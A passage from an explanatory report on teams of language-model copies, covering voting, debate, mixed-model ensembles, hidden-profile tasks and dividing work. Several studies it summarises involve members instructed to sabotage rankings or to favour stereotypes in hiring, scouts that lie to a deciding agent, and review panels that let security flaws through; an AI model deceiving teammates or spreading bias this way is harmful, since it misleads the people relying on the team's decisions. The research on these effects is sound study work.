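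| All three models | 47.6% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 54.0% |

Without personas, the mix beats copies of any single model by at least 4 to 6 points. With personas, it beats the best copies by 3 points with eight voters and loses to them by about a point with sixteen. Each question is worth 0.8 points, so the differences with personas are too small to mean much. The paper also reports that mixing beat the best single model by up to 14 points, but that figure comes from teams that debated before answering. Copies of Qwen and Llama, the strongest teams of copies in the votes, did much worse in the debates, so the mix was compared with weaker teams there.

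Personas helped copies of Qwen and Llama in this test, but not necessarily by making them diverse. The plain copies had no persona, so copies that all shared one good persona might have gained as much. In an additional test with GPT-5 mini, two plain copies scored 0% on the logic questions, and two copies with personas scored 36%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the plain copies were probably failing to answer in a usable form. If so, the personas raised the score by fixing the format of the answers rather than by making the copies diverse.

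### When a vote beats its best member

Suppose the best model votes with two others, and its answer stands if all three disagree. The vote then departs from the best model only when the other two agree on a different answer. So

score of the vote = score of the best model + A − B,

where A is the share of questions on which the best model is wrong and both others are right, and B is the share on which the best model is right and both others give the same wrong answer.

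If errors were independent, a majority vote could easily beat the best model alone. Suppose each question has two options, the best model is right 90% of the time, and two other models are each right 80% of the time. The other two would correct the best model's mistake on 0.1 × 0.8², or 6.4%, of questions (A) and overrule its right answer on 0.9 × 0.2², or 3.6% (B), so the vote would score 92.8%. The vote would beat the best model as long as the other two were each right more than 75% of the time.

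The result changes when the models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose that each helper is still right 80% of the time overall, but on only 30% of the questions that the best model misses. Each is then right on about 85.6% of the others. If the helpers' errors are otherwise independent, A falls to 0.9% and B to 1.9%, so the vote scores 89.0%, one percentage point below the best model. The team still beats its average member, which scores 83%.

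This happened in the Colombian test, where a vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. That was almost 10 points above the average member (74.6%) but 6 points below the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). Three other models also beat the vote. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, noting that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That explains why the vote scored below the roughly 98% that 15 independent voters of average quality would have reached. But the models' unequal accuracy also matters, because each had one vote even though their scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

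A team of similarly good models doesn't always beat the best one. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation (2026)*, most of the models were within about two points of each other on one text-labelling task. Their majority vote scored 95.2%, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of them. The difference is within the margin of error, so the vote did about as well as the best model, but it cost much more.

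Chen tried all 455 trios of 15 models. On average, a trio's vote scored 2 points below its best member on the easier benchmarks and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro. These averages include many trios that nobody would choose, with one strong model and two weak ones, but they still show that picking models for variety without regard to quality is a bad idea.

The fairest test of a team of different models is to compare it with copies of the best model. In 2025, Wenzhe Li and colleagues did this for systems in which a model reads several answers and writes a combined one. They found that using repeated answers from the best model, a method they called Self-MoA, often beat using answers from different models. Chen summarises their explanation as a trade-off between quality and diversity, in which mixing models helps only when they are of similar quality.

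Chen's own experiment supports that explanation. It compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three models in a group with accuracies from 74% to 86.5%. The three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average, with a gain of 1 to 5 points depending on how the data were split. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant. So a well-matched mix can beat copies of the best model, but the gain is modest and the evidence comes mostly from one setting.

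### Choosing the members

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models. Replacing a model with a less accurate one can therefore help only when errors are correlated.

They tested this on yes-or-no medical questions with 12 models, using labelled examples to learn how to interpret each pattern of answers. Together, the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0%, no better than the best model alone, at about 16.9%. A team chosen for both accuracy and different errors had an error rate of 16.3%. It kept the two strongest OpenAI models and added Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third method put more weight on avoiding overlap and brought in weaker models such as GPT-4.1 nano, which was right only 67% of the time. Its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

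The balanced method again did best on general-knowledge questions. With six models, its error rate was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. Gains of less than a percentage point are small for five or six times as many calls. They also required thousands of questions with known answers, which many users don't have.

Another approach, called routing, is to pick one model for each question. A router that always picked a model that was right would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points on Chen's easier benchmarks. A trained router gained only half a point, and two more sophisticated ones did worse than the best model alone. GPT-5 mini, given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. It is apparently hard to tell from a question's wording which model will get it right.

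A mixed team is therefore most promising when a reliable checker can recognise a right answer from any member, because a weaker model then needs to succeed only on questions the best one rarely gets right. Without a checker, the members should be close in quality and fail on different questions. If one model is clearly stronger, a vote with equal weights will usually beat the average member but not the best one. An operator can find out which case applies by testing the candidates on a few hundred questions with known answers and comparing the mixed team with the same number of answers from the best model.

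## Discussion among copies

In a discussion, each copy can read what the others wrote and revise its own answer, whereas voting, averaging and checking keep the copies apart until they have finished. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the best-known version, multi-agent debate, in 2023. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), debate produced more accurate answers to factual and arithmetic questions than a single call to the same model. Later experiments have mostly investigated what causes that improvement.

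### How a debate works

A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each copy answers the question alone.
2. Software sends every copy the question again, together with its own previous answer and the answers of its peers, usually with their reasoning.
3. All the copies write new answers at the same time, so each responds to the previous round.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and a vote among the final answers decides.

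In some versions, each copy reads only a few other copies' answers, which saves tokens. In others, a central copy reads all the answers and writes the revised answer.

Suppose three copies answer 42, two answer 48, and one of the two changes to 42 after discussion. It may have found its mistake by reworking the problem, learned of the mistake from a peer's reasoning, or followed the majority without finding any mistake. The explanation affects whether discussion is worth paying for, because a copy can reconsider without reading its peers' answers, and a vote already follows the majority at a much lower cost.

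### Second thoughts, arguments and pressure to agree

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these explanations. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Each copy then answered nearly all of the disputed questions again under three conditions. In one it only reconsidered its answer, in another it also saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

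Copies changed 37% of their answers on the disputed questions when they reconsidered them without any information about their peers. Counting every change during a debate as persuasion would therefore greatly overstate the influence of peers. Among the answers that copies kept after reconsidering, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only its peers' answers. Another 15% changed only when the copy also saw its peers' reasoning.

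Seeing their peers' reasoning led copies to abandon a right answer slightly more often than to adopt one. Of the 487 answers that changed only after a copy saw its peers' reasoning, 166 went from right to wrong, 146 went from wrong to right, and the other 175 went from one wrong answer to another.

| Condition | Average copy, disputed questions | Vote of five, all questions | Tokens per question |
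| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

A single copy scored 75.1% using 700 tokens. The full debate scored 2.2 points higher using ten times as many tokens. About half of that gain came from voting and half from reconsidering. Discussion with peers made the average copy more accurate but did not make the vote more accurate. For example, if three of five copies are right and the other two switch to their answer, average accuracy rises from 60% to 100% but the result of the vote stays the same. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

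Copies that were wrong also had few chances to learn from a peer. Among those that stuck to a wrong answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues tested the effect of correct peers directly by constructing sets of four peer answers. GPT-4o was right 6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. A copy that mostly followed the majority would show a similar pattern.

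These rates depend heavily on the model. When they reconsidered alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on disputed questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Copies can also sound agreeable or hostile without changing their position, so agreement in a transcript is poor evidence that anyone was persuaded. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three members discussed 50 opinion questions with no right answer. Members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of their replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10 to 19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their first one in more than 90% of cases, both in committees of copies and in committees of different models.

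### Why debate need not raise average accuracy

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a theoretical argument that debate alone does not make participants more accurate on average. In their model, each participant assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, every participant adds 1 to an answer's weight for each participant, including itself, that gave that answer.

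Let S be a member's total weight and p the share on the right answer. If the member sees n answers and c of them are right, its new share is (pS + c)/(S + n). When its peers are as good as it is, the expected value of c is np. So

expected new share = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. For example, suppose a copy gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, then sees five answers, each of which adds 1 to the matching weight. On average three are right, so the right answer's share of the total weight stays at 9/15, or 60%. Four right answers would raise that share to 67% and two would lower it to 53%, but over many debates the rises and falls cancel out.

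Discussion can even make the vote slightly less accurate, because members that have seen the same answers are no longer independent. In this example, the chance that a majority of the five members is right falls from 68.3% before discussion to 67.5% after one round.

The first assumption, that peers are equally good on average, is reasonable for copies with the same prompt. The other assumptions are more debatable. In the theorem, members count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, and members never find their own mistakes. Because the theorem assumes that members ignore arguments, it can't show that good arguments don't help.

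Experiments can test whether the assumptions hold. Choi and colleagues found that members' average accuracy stayed almost the same from round to round. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 9 points, but only on disputed questions, which made up about a fifth of the total. Over all questions, the gain was about 2 points, and more than half of it came from reconsidering alone.

Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting among five copies on seven question sets. These are the average scores:

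| Model | One copy | Vote | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote was ahead by 2.5 points even with arithmetic excluded.

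When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84%. This shows how much debate could improve accuracy if copies kept their right answers. They also tried versions that steered copies towards the majority's answer without using the answer key. These scored about 76% at best, slightly below the plain vote.

### Debate with a matched budget

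Those comparisons favored debate, because five copies that answer once and then revise twice write 15 responses, while a vote among five copies needs only five. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers. Across 23 small models, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics and 6.6 points on a test of general knowledge, but it had no measurable advantage over the nine-answer vote on either. In another test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round.

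*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarises two other comparisons with matched budgets. In the first, a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, and those designs became competitive only when the supplied text was heavily corrupted. In the second, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, a difference within the margin of error. In the same experiment, no arrangement of copies of an 8-billion-parameter model matched one call to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

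Debate can also make copies worse at judging other models' work. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had three small models decide whether answers were correct and then criticise one another's verdicts. The debate lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried, including teams of copies.

### Thirty debaters that count as about one

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the effect of real peers differently. Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B answered alone and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read its peers' answers to the same question. In the self-correction condition, it read its own previous answer, formatted as if a peer had written it. In a third condition, it read peers' answers to unrelated questions.

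A single copy solved about 10% of the GSM-Hard mathematics problems. Self-correction raised the score by 18.2 points and debate by 16.4. On all three question sets, a statistical test found that debate and self-correction differed by less than 5 points. Discussion with other copies might therefore help or hurt by a few points compared with self-correction, but most of the improvement came from answering again. The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, so a copy could use written reasoning only when it revised its answer. Answering again probably helps less when models reason first.

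Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how much variety remained in a team's final answers. They started from the formula for effective team size, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), and replaced the fixed correlation with one that can fall as the team grows, c × N^(−b). This gives

effective team size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b)).

If b is 0, the correlation stays at c as the team grows, and no team can count as more than 1/c members. If b is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If b is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team. For debate on hard multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and b was 0, so 30 debaters count as 30/(1 + 0.85 × 29), or about 1.2.

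In this use of the formula, the correlation measures agreement between answers, not shared errors. With the fitted values of c and b, teams of 30 have these effective sizes:

| Condition | Hard multiple choice | GSM-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Self-correction | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Unrelated peer text | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Debate | 1.2 | 1.8 |

On the multiple-choice questions, copies that never communicated also had an effective size of only 1.1, so debate did not cause the low figure. On GSM-Hard, debate did remove most of the variety in the copies' answers, but the team's accuracy hardly suffered, probably because much of that variety consisted of different wrong numbers. The formula is still useful for planning. When fitted to teams of two, three and five, it predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model family.

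According to the same paper, the number of peers a copy reads per round and the number of rounds affect agreement only through their product. Suppose a copy with a minority answer has probability a of switching to the leading answer each time it reads a peer that holds that answer. It keeps its own answer with probability (1 − a)^k after reading k such peers, and (1 − a)^(kt) after t rounds. If a is 5%, reading four peers in each of three rounds leaves 0.95^12, or 54%, of the original disagreement, as does reading two peers in each of six rounds. The proof assumes that nearly all copies already agree, that none abandons the leading answer, and that the leading answer never changes.

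On GSM-Hard, these two arrangements did produce nearly the same agreement, within 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction worked less well for single rounds. On the multiple-choice questions, agreement ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 among arrangements with a product of four. The result concerns only agreement, so it doesn't show that an extra peer and an extra round affect accuracy equally.

In their later study of 13 models, Fortuna and Bertalanič again let copies revise twice. With five copies, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). That fits the idea that copies mainly benefit from a second chance, but it could also mean that one peer supplies everything useful that 29 would. The study has no condition in which a copy revises without peers, which would help separate the two explanations.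 The self-correction result from the earlier paper makes the second-chance explanation more likely.

The two models that reason before they answer gained much less from revision, 3.2 and 6.7 points across all five question sets. Increasing the discussion from five to 30 copies lowered accuracy after revision for six models, raised it for three and made no clear difference for four. On problems that ask for rough estimates, revision changed accuracy by less than a point at every team size.

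### Panels that grow more alike

Teams of copies also make judgments that have no answer key. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied panels that scored computer code, job applicants and scientific papers over five rounds. Members shared one model but had different roles, such as checking the code's security or its readability. Between rounds, they received the panel's feedback.

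The scores changed in three ways. The variance among members' scores typically fell by about half or more. The panel's average moved towards one end of the scale, by up to half a point. Its judgment also became harder to shift, with the last change less than about a fifth of the first. These trends aren't faults in themselves, since a panel settling on a correct judgment would also show less variance and smaller changes, but the practical consequences are more worrying.

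Feedback from the panel reduced security flaws in the code by up to half overall. But among the programs the panel rated fit for use, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round, partly because the reviewers became too confident. Several of the same flaws, such as unsafe redirects to other websites, appeared with different models. In the peer-review test on 1,950 conference submissions, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated research fields widened over the rounds.

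The hiring experiment is the clearest evidence that members influence each other. Ganesh and colleagues made 40 versions of each résumé, which differed only in the gender and ethnicity they suggested. For two rounds, one member had instructions to favour stereotypical choices. The other members began to show the same bias, and it persisted after the researchers removed the instructions. The others never had those instructions, so they must have picked up the bias through the discussion. Panels of different models and repeated runs with different random draws had similar problems.

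### When members hold different facts

In most of these experiments, every copy had the same information, so the copies could offer each other reasoning but no new facts. Discussion can help more when the copies' contexts contain different information. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied human groups whose members had different information, using a type of task now called a hidden profile.

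Suppose four people must choose between candidates A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favour, and each also knows one equally important point in B's favour that the others don't. Each person sees three points for A and one for B, but the full evidence favours B four to three. Without discussion, they would vote unanimously for A, and adding more members with the same kind of partial information wouldn't change that. The group can find the right answer only if members share what they alone know and the others take it into account.

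Human groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. Groups of four agents, with the facts divided among them, chose between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 runs per model, groups of most models chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of runs, worse than tossing a coin, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85%. One agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. So if the facts fit into a single context, it is better to give them all to one instance than to divide them among four.

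Adding members to a group can bring in more facts but also create more disagreement. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes experiments at NTT Research in which each agent saw part of a hidden flag and the group had to name the country. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and declined towards 128. Larger groups could split because additional views sometimes supported both the right country and one with a similar flag. In one example, a group of 16 agreed on the right answer, while a group of 64 remained divided between two answers.

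How the group reached its decision also mattered. Results improved considerably when a GPT-5.4 manager combined the reports of GPT-4o observers, but a GPT-4o manager in the same role did much worse. The peak at 16 is specific to this game and these models, so it isn't a recommended team size.

### When one member is the expert

Even when a group knows who is best informed, it may not follow that member. In the yacht exercise from the first section, Pappu and colleagues gave only one member the experts' reasoning about how to rank the 15 items, and they ran a similar test about a crash on the Moon. The teams were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four copies of GPT-4o mini, or two of each. Their ranking errors were 56% larger than the informed member's in the yacht exercise and 79% larger in the Moon exercise. Naming the informed member in the prompts didn't help, as the errors were then 59%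 and 82% larger. Human groups usually match their best member once they know who it is.

The results were better in one hidden-profile task, in which each member knew decisive facts about a different candidate for student president. Telling the team who knew what reduced the excess error from 66% to 17%, although the 17% figure is imprecise.

The teams may often have failed because they compromised. In one discussion about the Moon, the expert explained why a heating unit was of little use, and another member suggested moving it up the list to eighth place anyway. The more often members proposed compromises of this kind, the further the team fell short of its expert on the Moon task and the student president task. Teams did better when they deferred to their expert more often. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors.

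Averaging the members' rankings would explain why larger teams fell further behind their expert. If the expert ranks an item 3rd and everyone else ranks it 11th, the average is 7th in a team of two and 10th in a team of eight.

The same arithmetic limits the damage a bad member can do. If one member insists on ranking an item 15th and the others prefer 5th, the average is 10 in a team of two but only about 6 in a team of eight. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's rankings barely got worse. This is compatible with the hiring experiment, where a biased member did influence the others, because a small, consistent bias can matter a great deal in hiring but would hardly show in the total error of a ranking.

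The shortfall of 6.3 to 41.1% mentioned in the first section comes from Pappu and colleagues' tests of different, stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their paper presents it as the result for teams that knew who the expert was, but the detailed scores show something different:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member on each question |
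| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The reported range is the shortfall from the last column for teams that did not know who the expert was. When the prompts named the expert, the shortfall was about 4 to 24%. The last column is also a demanding standard, since it assumes that someone always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. Compared with the best single model, teams that didn't know who the expert was were slightly behind on four benchmarks and far behind on one, while teams that did know were ahead on four of the five. The second result favors discussion unfairly, because the researchers chose which member to name for each question by using the correct answers,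 which nobody has in practice.

### Why one level of trust is not enough

The groups in the hidden-profile test may have trusted each other too little, but agents can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's tests, one agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

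More scepticism would help in the second test and hurt in the first, where the group has to believe a single member who contradicts everyone else. Suppose that a lone dissenter is right in 60% of cases and lying or mistaken in the other 40%, and that the group believes dissenters with probability q. It then makes the right call with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The group does best by always believing the dissenter, but it is still wrong 40% of the time. If dissenters were usually wrong, the group would do best by never believing them, but it would then miss every case in which one was right. Whatever the value of q, the group will sometimes believe a dissenter who is wrong or reject one who is right.

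The group needs some way to tell whether the dissenter is right. With a test of the dissenter's evidence that accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, it would be right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80%, or 86%, of the time. Overlapping reports, a source's past record, or a document that the others can read can each serve as such a test. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from people who stand to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents have few such arrangements yet, and a copy starting with a fresh context doesn't remember which of its peers was right last time.

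## Dividing one task among copies

When copies vote, search or debate, each works on the whole problem. A team can also split a job, so that each copy does a different part and software or another copy combines the parts. The two main reasons to do this are that the team may finish sooner and that a large job may not fit into one context.

### How much time a team can save

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much time extra processors can save, and his formula applies to any team. Suppose that workers can share a fraction p of a job equally, while the rest consists of steps that have to happen one after another. If one worker needs an hour, N workers need (1 − p) hours for the sequential steps and p/N hours for the rest. The speedup, which is how many times faster the team is than one worker, is therefore

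S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

| Share of the job that workers can split | 2 workers | 5 workers | 20 workers | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by N gives N/(1 + (N − 1)(1 − p)). This is the formula for effective team size, with the sequential share, 1 − p, in place of the correlation r. As N grows, a team's speedup levels off at 1/(1 − p), just as its effective size levels off at 1/r.

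Amdahl's law ignores the cost of coordination. If every copy exchanges messages with every other copy, a team of five has 10 pairs to keep in touch and a team of 50 has 1,225. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law adds a term for this:

S = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)),

where a is the sequential share and b reflects the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent. With a at 10% and b at 1%, a team is fastest with nine or ten workers, at about 3.6 times the speed of one. Twenty workers manage only 3.0. Under Amdahl's law an extra worker never slows a job down, but once coordination has a price, it can.

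### Coding teams of up to five copies

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law with the twenty-part programming jobs from the first section. The jobs were to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse simulated data and draw an image. Each job came in three versions. In the most divisible, 18 of the 20 parts were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten parts formed a chain in which each had to wait for the one before. In the most sequential, 16 parts depended on each other. Each team consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

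When the researchers assigned the parts beforehand, more divisible jobs gained more from extra copies, consistent with the law. But even on the most divisible jobs, the median speedup was 2.19, significantly below the law's limit. Teams of Claude came close to the limit, and the other two models caused most of the shortfall. On the most sequential jobs, the average speedup was 1.13, close to the law's limit of 1.19 for five workers. Those teams were inefficient because they used nearly six times as many tokens, not because they were badly organised.

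Amdahl's law assumes that no other work happens during the sequential steps, so jobs like these can exceed its limit. In the mixed version, one copy could work through the chain of ten while a second copy did the ten independent parts. If all parts took equally long, two copies would finish in half the time. That is a speedup of 2, compared with the limit of 1.33 under Amdahl's law. The teams therefore missed somewhat more of the possible saving than the comparison with the law suggests.

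In a second experiment, the copies chose their own parts and messaged each other about who would do what. Their median speedup was 0.88, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one copy working alone. Teams with assigned parts had a median speedup of 1.36. Copies edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started on a part before the parts it depended on existed. The median number of failed tests was 19 in self-organised teams and 4 in teams with assigned parts. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were no faster.

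Fixed assignments made teams more vulnerable to a slow copy, because its teammates had to wait, while copies in a self-organised team could pick up unfinished work. The slowest copy lagged behind the average by a median of 2.6 seconds per round with fixed assignments and 1.4 seconds without. That difference is small compared with the 15 extra tests that self-organised teams failed. However, the researchers had divided the jobs themselves and knew which parts depended on which. In most real projects, someone has to work that out first, and the comparison left out that work.

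### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Speed is not the only thing that division can change. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether teams get more tasks right. (This is a different group from the one that compared the errors of over 350 models.) They tested nine models on six benchmarks that require many steps and the use of tools, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Apart from the single agent, there were four arrangements:

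- Independent copies work alone, and software simply joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating copy assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the copies debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between members.

These are the average success rates for a single agent and for the best and worst kind of team:

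| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
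| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The paper reports these results as relative changes, from a gain of 80.8% in financial analysis to a loss of 70% in planning. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To judge a merger, one copy can read regulatory news, a second can read the company's official filings and a third can study the likely effects on operations, while a coordinator combines their findings. A single agent tended to look into these one after another and covered less. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent crafts an object from materials it already has, which may take three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft. Teams had one copy research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the object. The first two jobs were nearly worthless,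 since looking up a recipe is instant and every copy can see the inventory. The messages about them also used up tokens.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents start to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. On software repair and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the table above contains exceptions. Decentralised teams gained on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%. The statistical support is also weak. There are only six benchmarks, and the term that expresses the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between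 results from the same benchmark. The analysis then supports only the less interesting finding that success rates are higher on tasks that are easy for a single agent.

The paper gives an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent copies and 4.4 for centralised teams, with a single agent at 1. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent copies made 17 times as many mistakes. Independent copies failed 63.0% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed 53.7% and single agents 53.4%. The software that joined the independent copies' outputs never compared them, so the figures aren't evidence against voting.

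Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict success rates, using inputs that included how much the agents communicated and how much their work overlapped. It explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full formula picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of new cases, but these came from the same six benchmarks. It predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that was not used to fit it, so it is not yet a reliable guide for a new kind of work.

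The teams may also have used more tokens than the single agents. According to the paper, both had the same number of tokens, on average 4,800 per trial. But it reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and between 13.6 and 42.4 for teams. Given the success rates, these figures imply that teams used 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens. If so, part of the teams' gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens, and their losses on other tasks are worse than they look.

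### One instance playing every part

If all members of a team are copies of one model, a single instance might be able to do the work of all of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* makes this argument formally. At each step, some rule decides which member acts next. The model receives that member's instructions and the history so far, writes a message and perhaps uses a tool, and the result is added to the history. A single instance can receive the same instructions and history at each step. Because it also has the same weights, it writes each possible message with the same probability as the team member would. Each possible outcome of the first step is therefore as likely for the single instance as for the team. The same is true of every later step, given the steps before it, and so of the whole run.

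The proof in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) has three premises:

1. A tool always gives the same result for the same input.
2. The choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
3. The model generates text without chance, or both systems use the same random draws.

The third premise is stricter than necessary. Ordinary sampling would be enough, because the claim is only that each outcome has the same probability under both systems, not that two particular runs match.

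A single instance may also need less computation. As a model reads text, the server stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Suppose five roles work in turn on a 10,000-token document, and each adds 1,000 tokens for the next to read. Five separate copies process 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 14,000 tokens, or 60,000 in total. One instance processes the document once and then only the additions, or 14,000 tokens in total. Much of this saving disappears if the server lets separate copies share stored results.

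The paper tested the idea with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering, using workflows from two programs that automatically design teams. With workflows from AFlow, the older program, one instance scored 1.2 points lower on average than separate copies, and 3.7 points lower on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With workflows from OneFlow, which the paper introduces, one instance scored 0.4 points higher on average. Using one instance would cut costs by an estimated 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow if caching were ideal.

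The compute-saving version of the single instance differs slightly from the one in the proof because it keeps everything in a single conversation. When it plays the reviewer, it has already read the author's reasoning, which a separate reviewer might never see. An exact simulation would have to hide that reasoning by clearing the context between roles. The instance would then lose some of its cached work and effectively become a series of fresh copies.

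This matters when the reason for using a second copy is to get a fresh start, without an hour of work on a wrong approach in its context. The proof also doesn't account for the time that copies can save by working in parallel, and it assumes a context large enough for the whole history. These practical limits are the usual reasons for splitting a job, so the argument is strongest for short jobs whose steps must be done in order.

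### Equal budgets for thinking

A second theoretical argument for single instances concerns what gets lost in messages. Let C be everything a single instance can see, Y the right answer, and M a message that one copy writes for another on the basis of C. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. Anyone holding C could also write the message M and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so the best possible decision from C is at least as good as the best possible decision from M.

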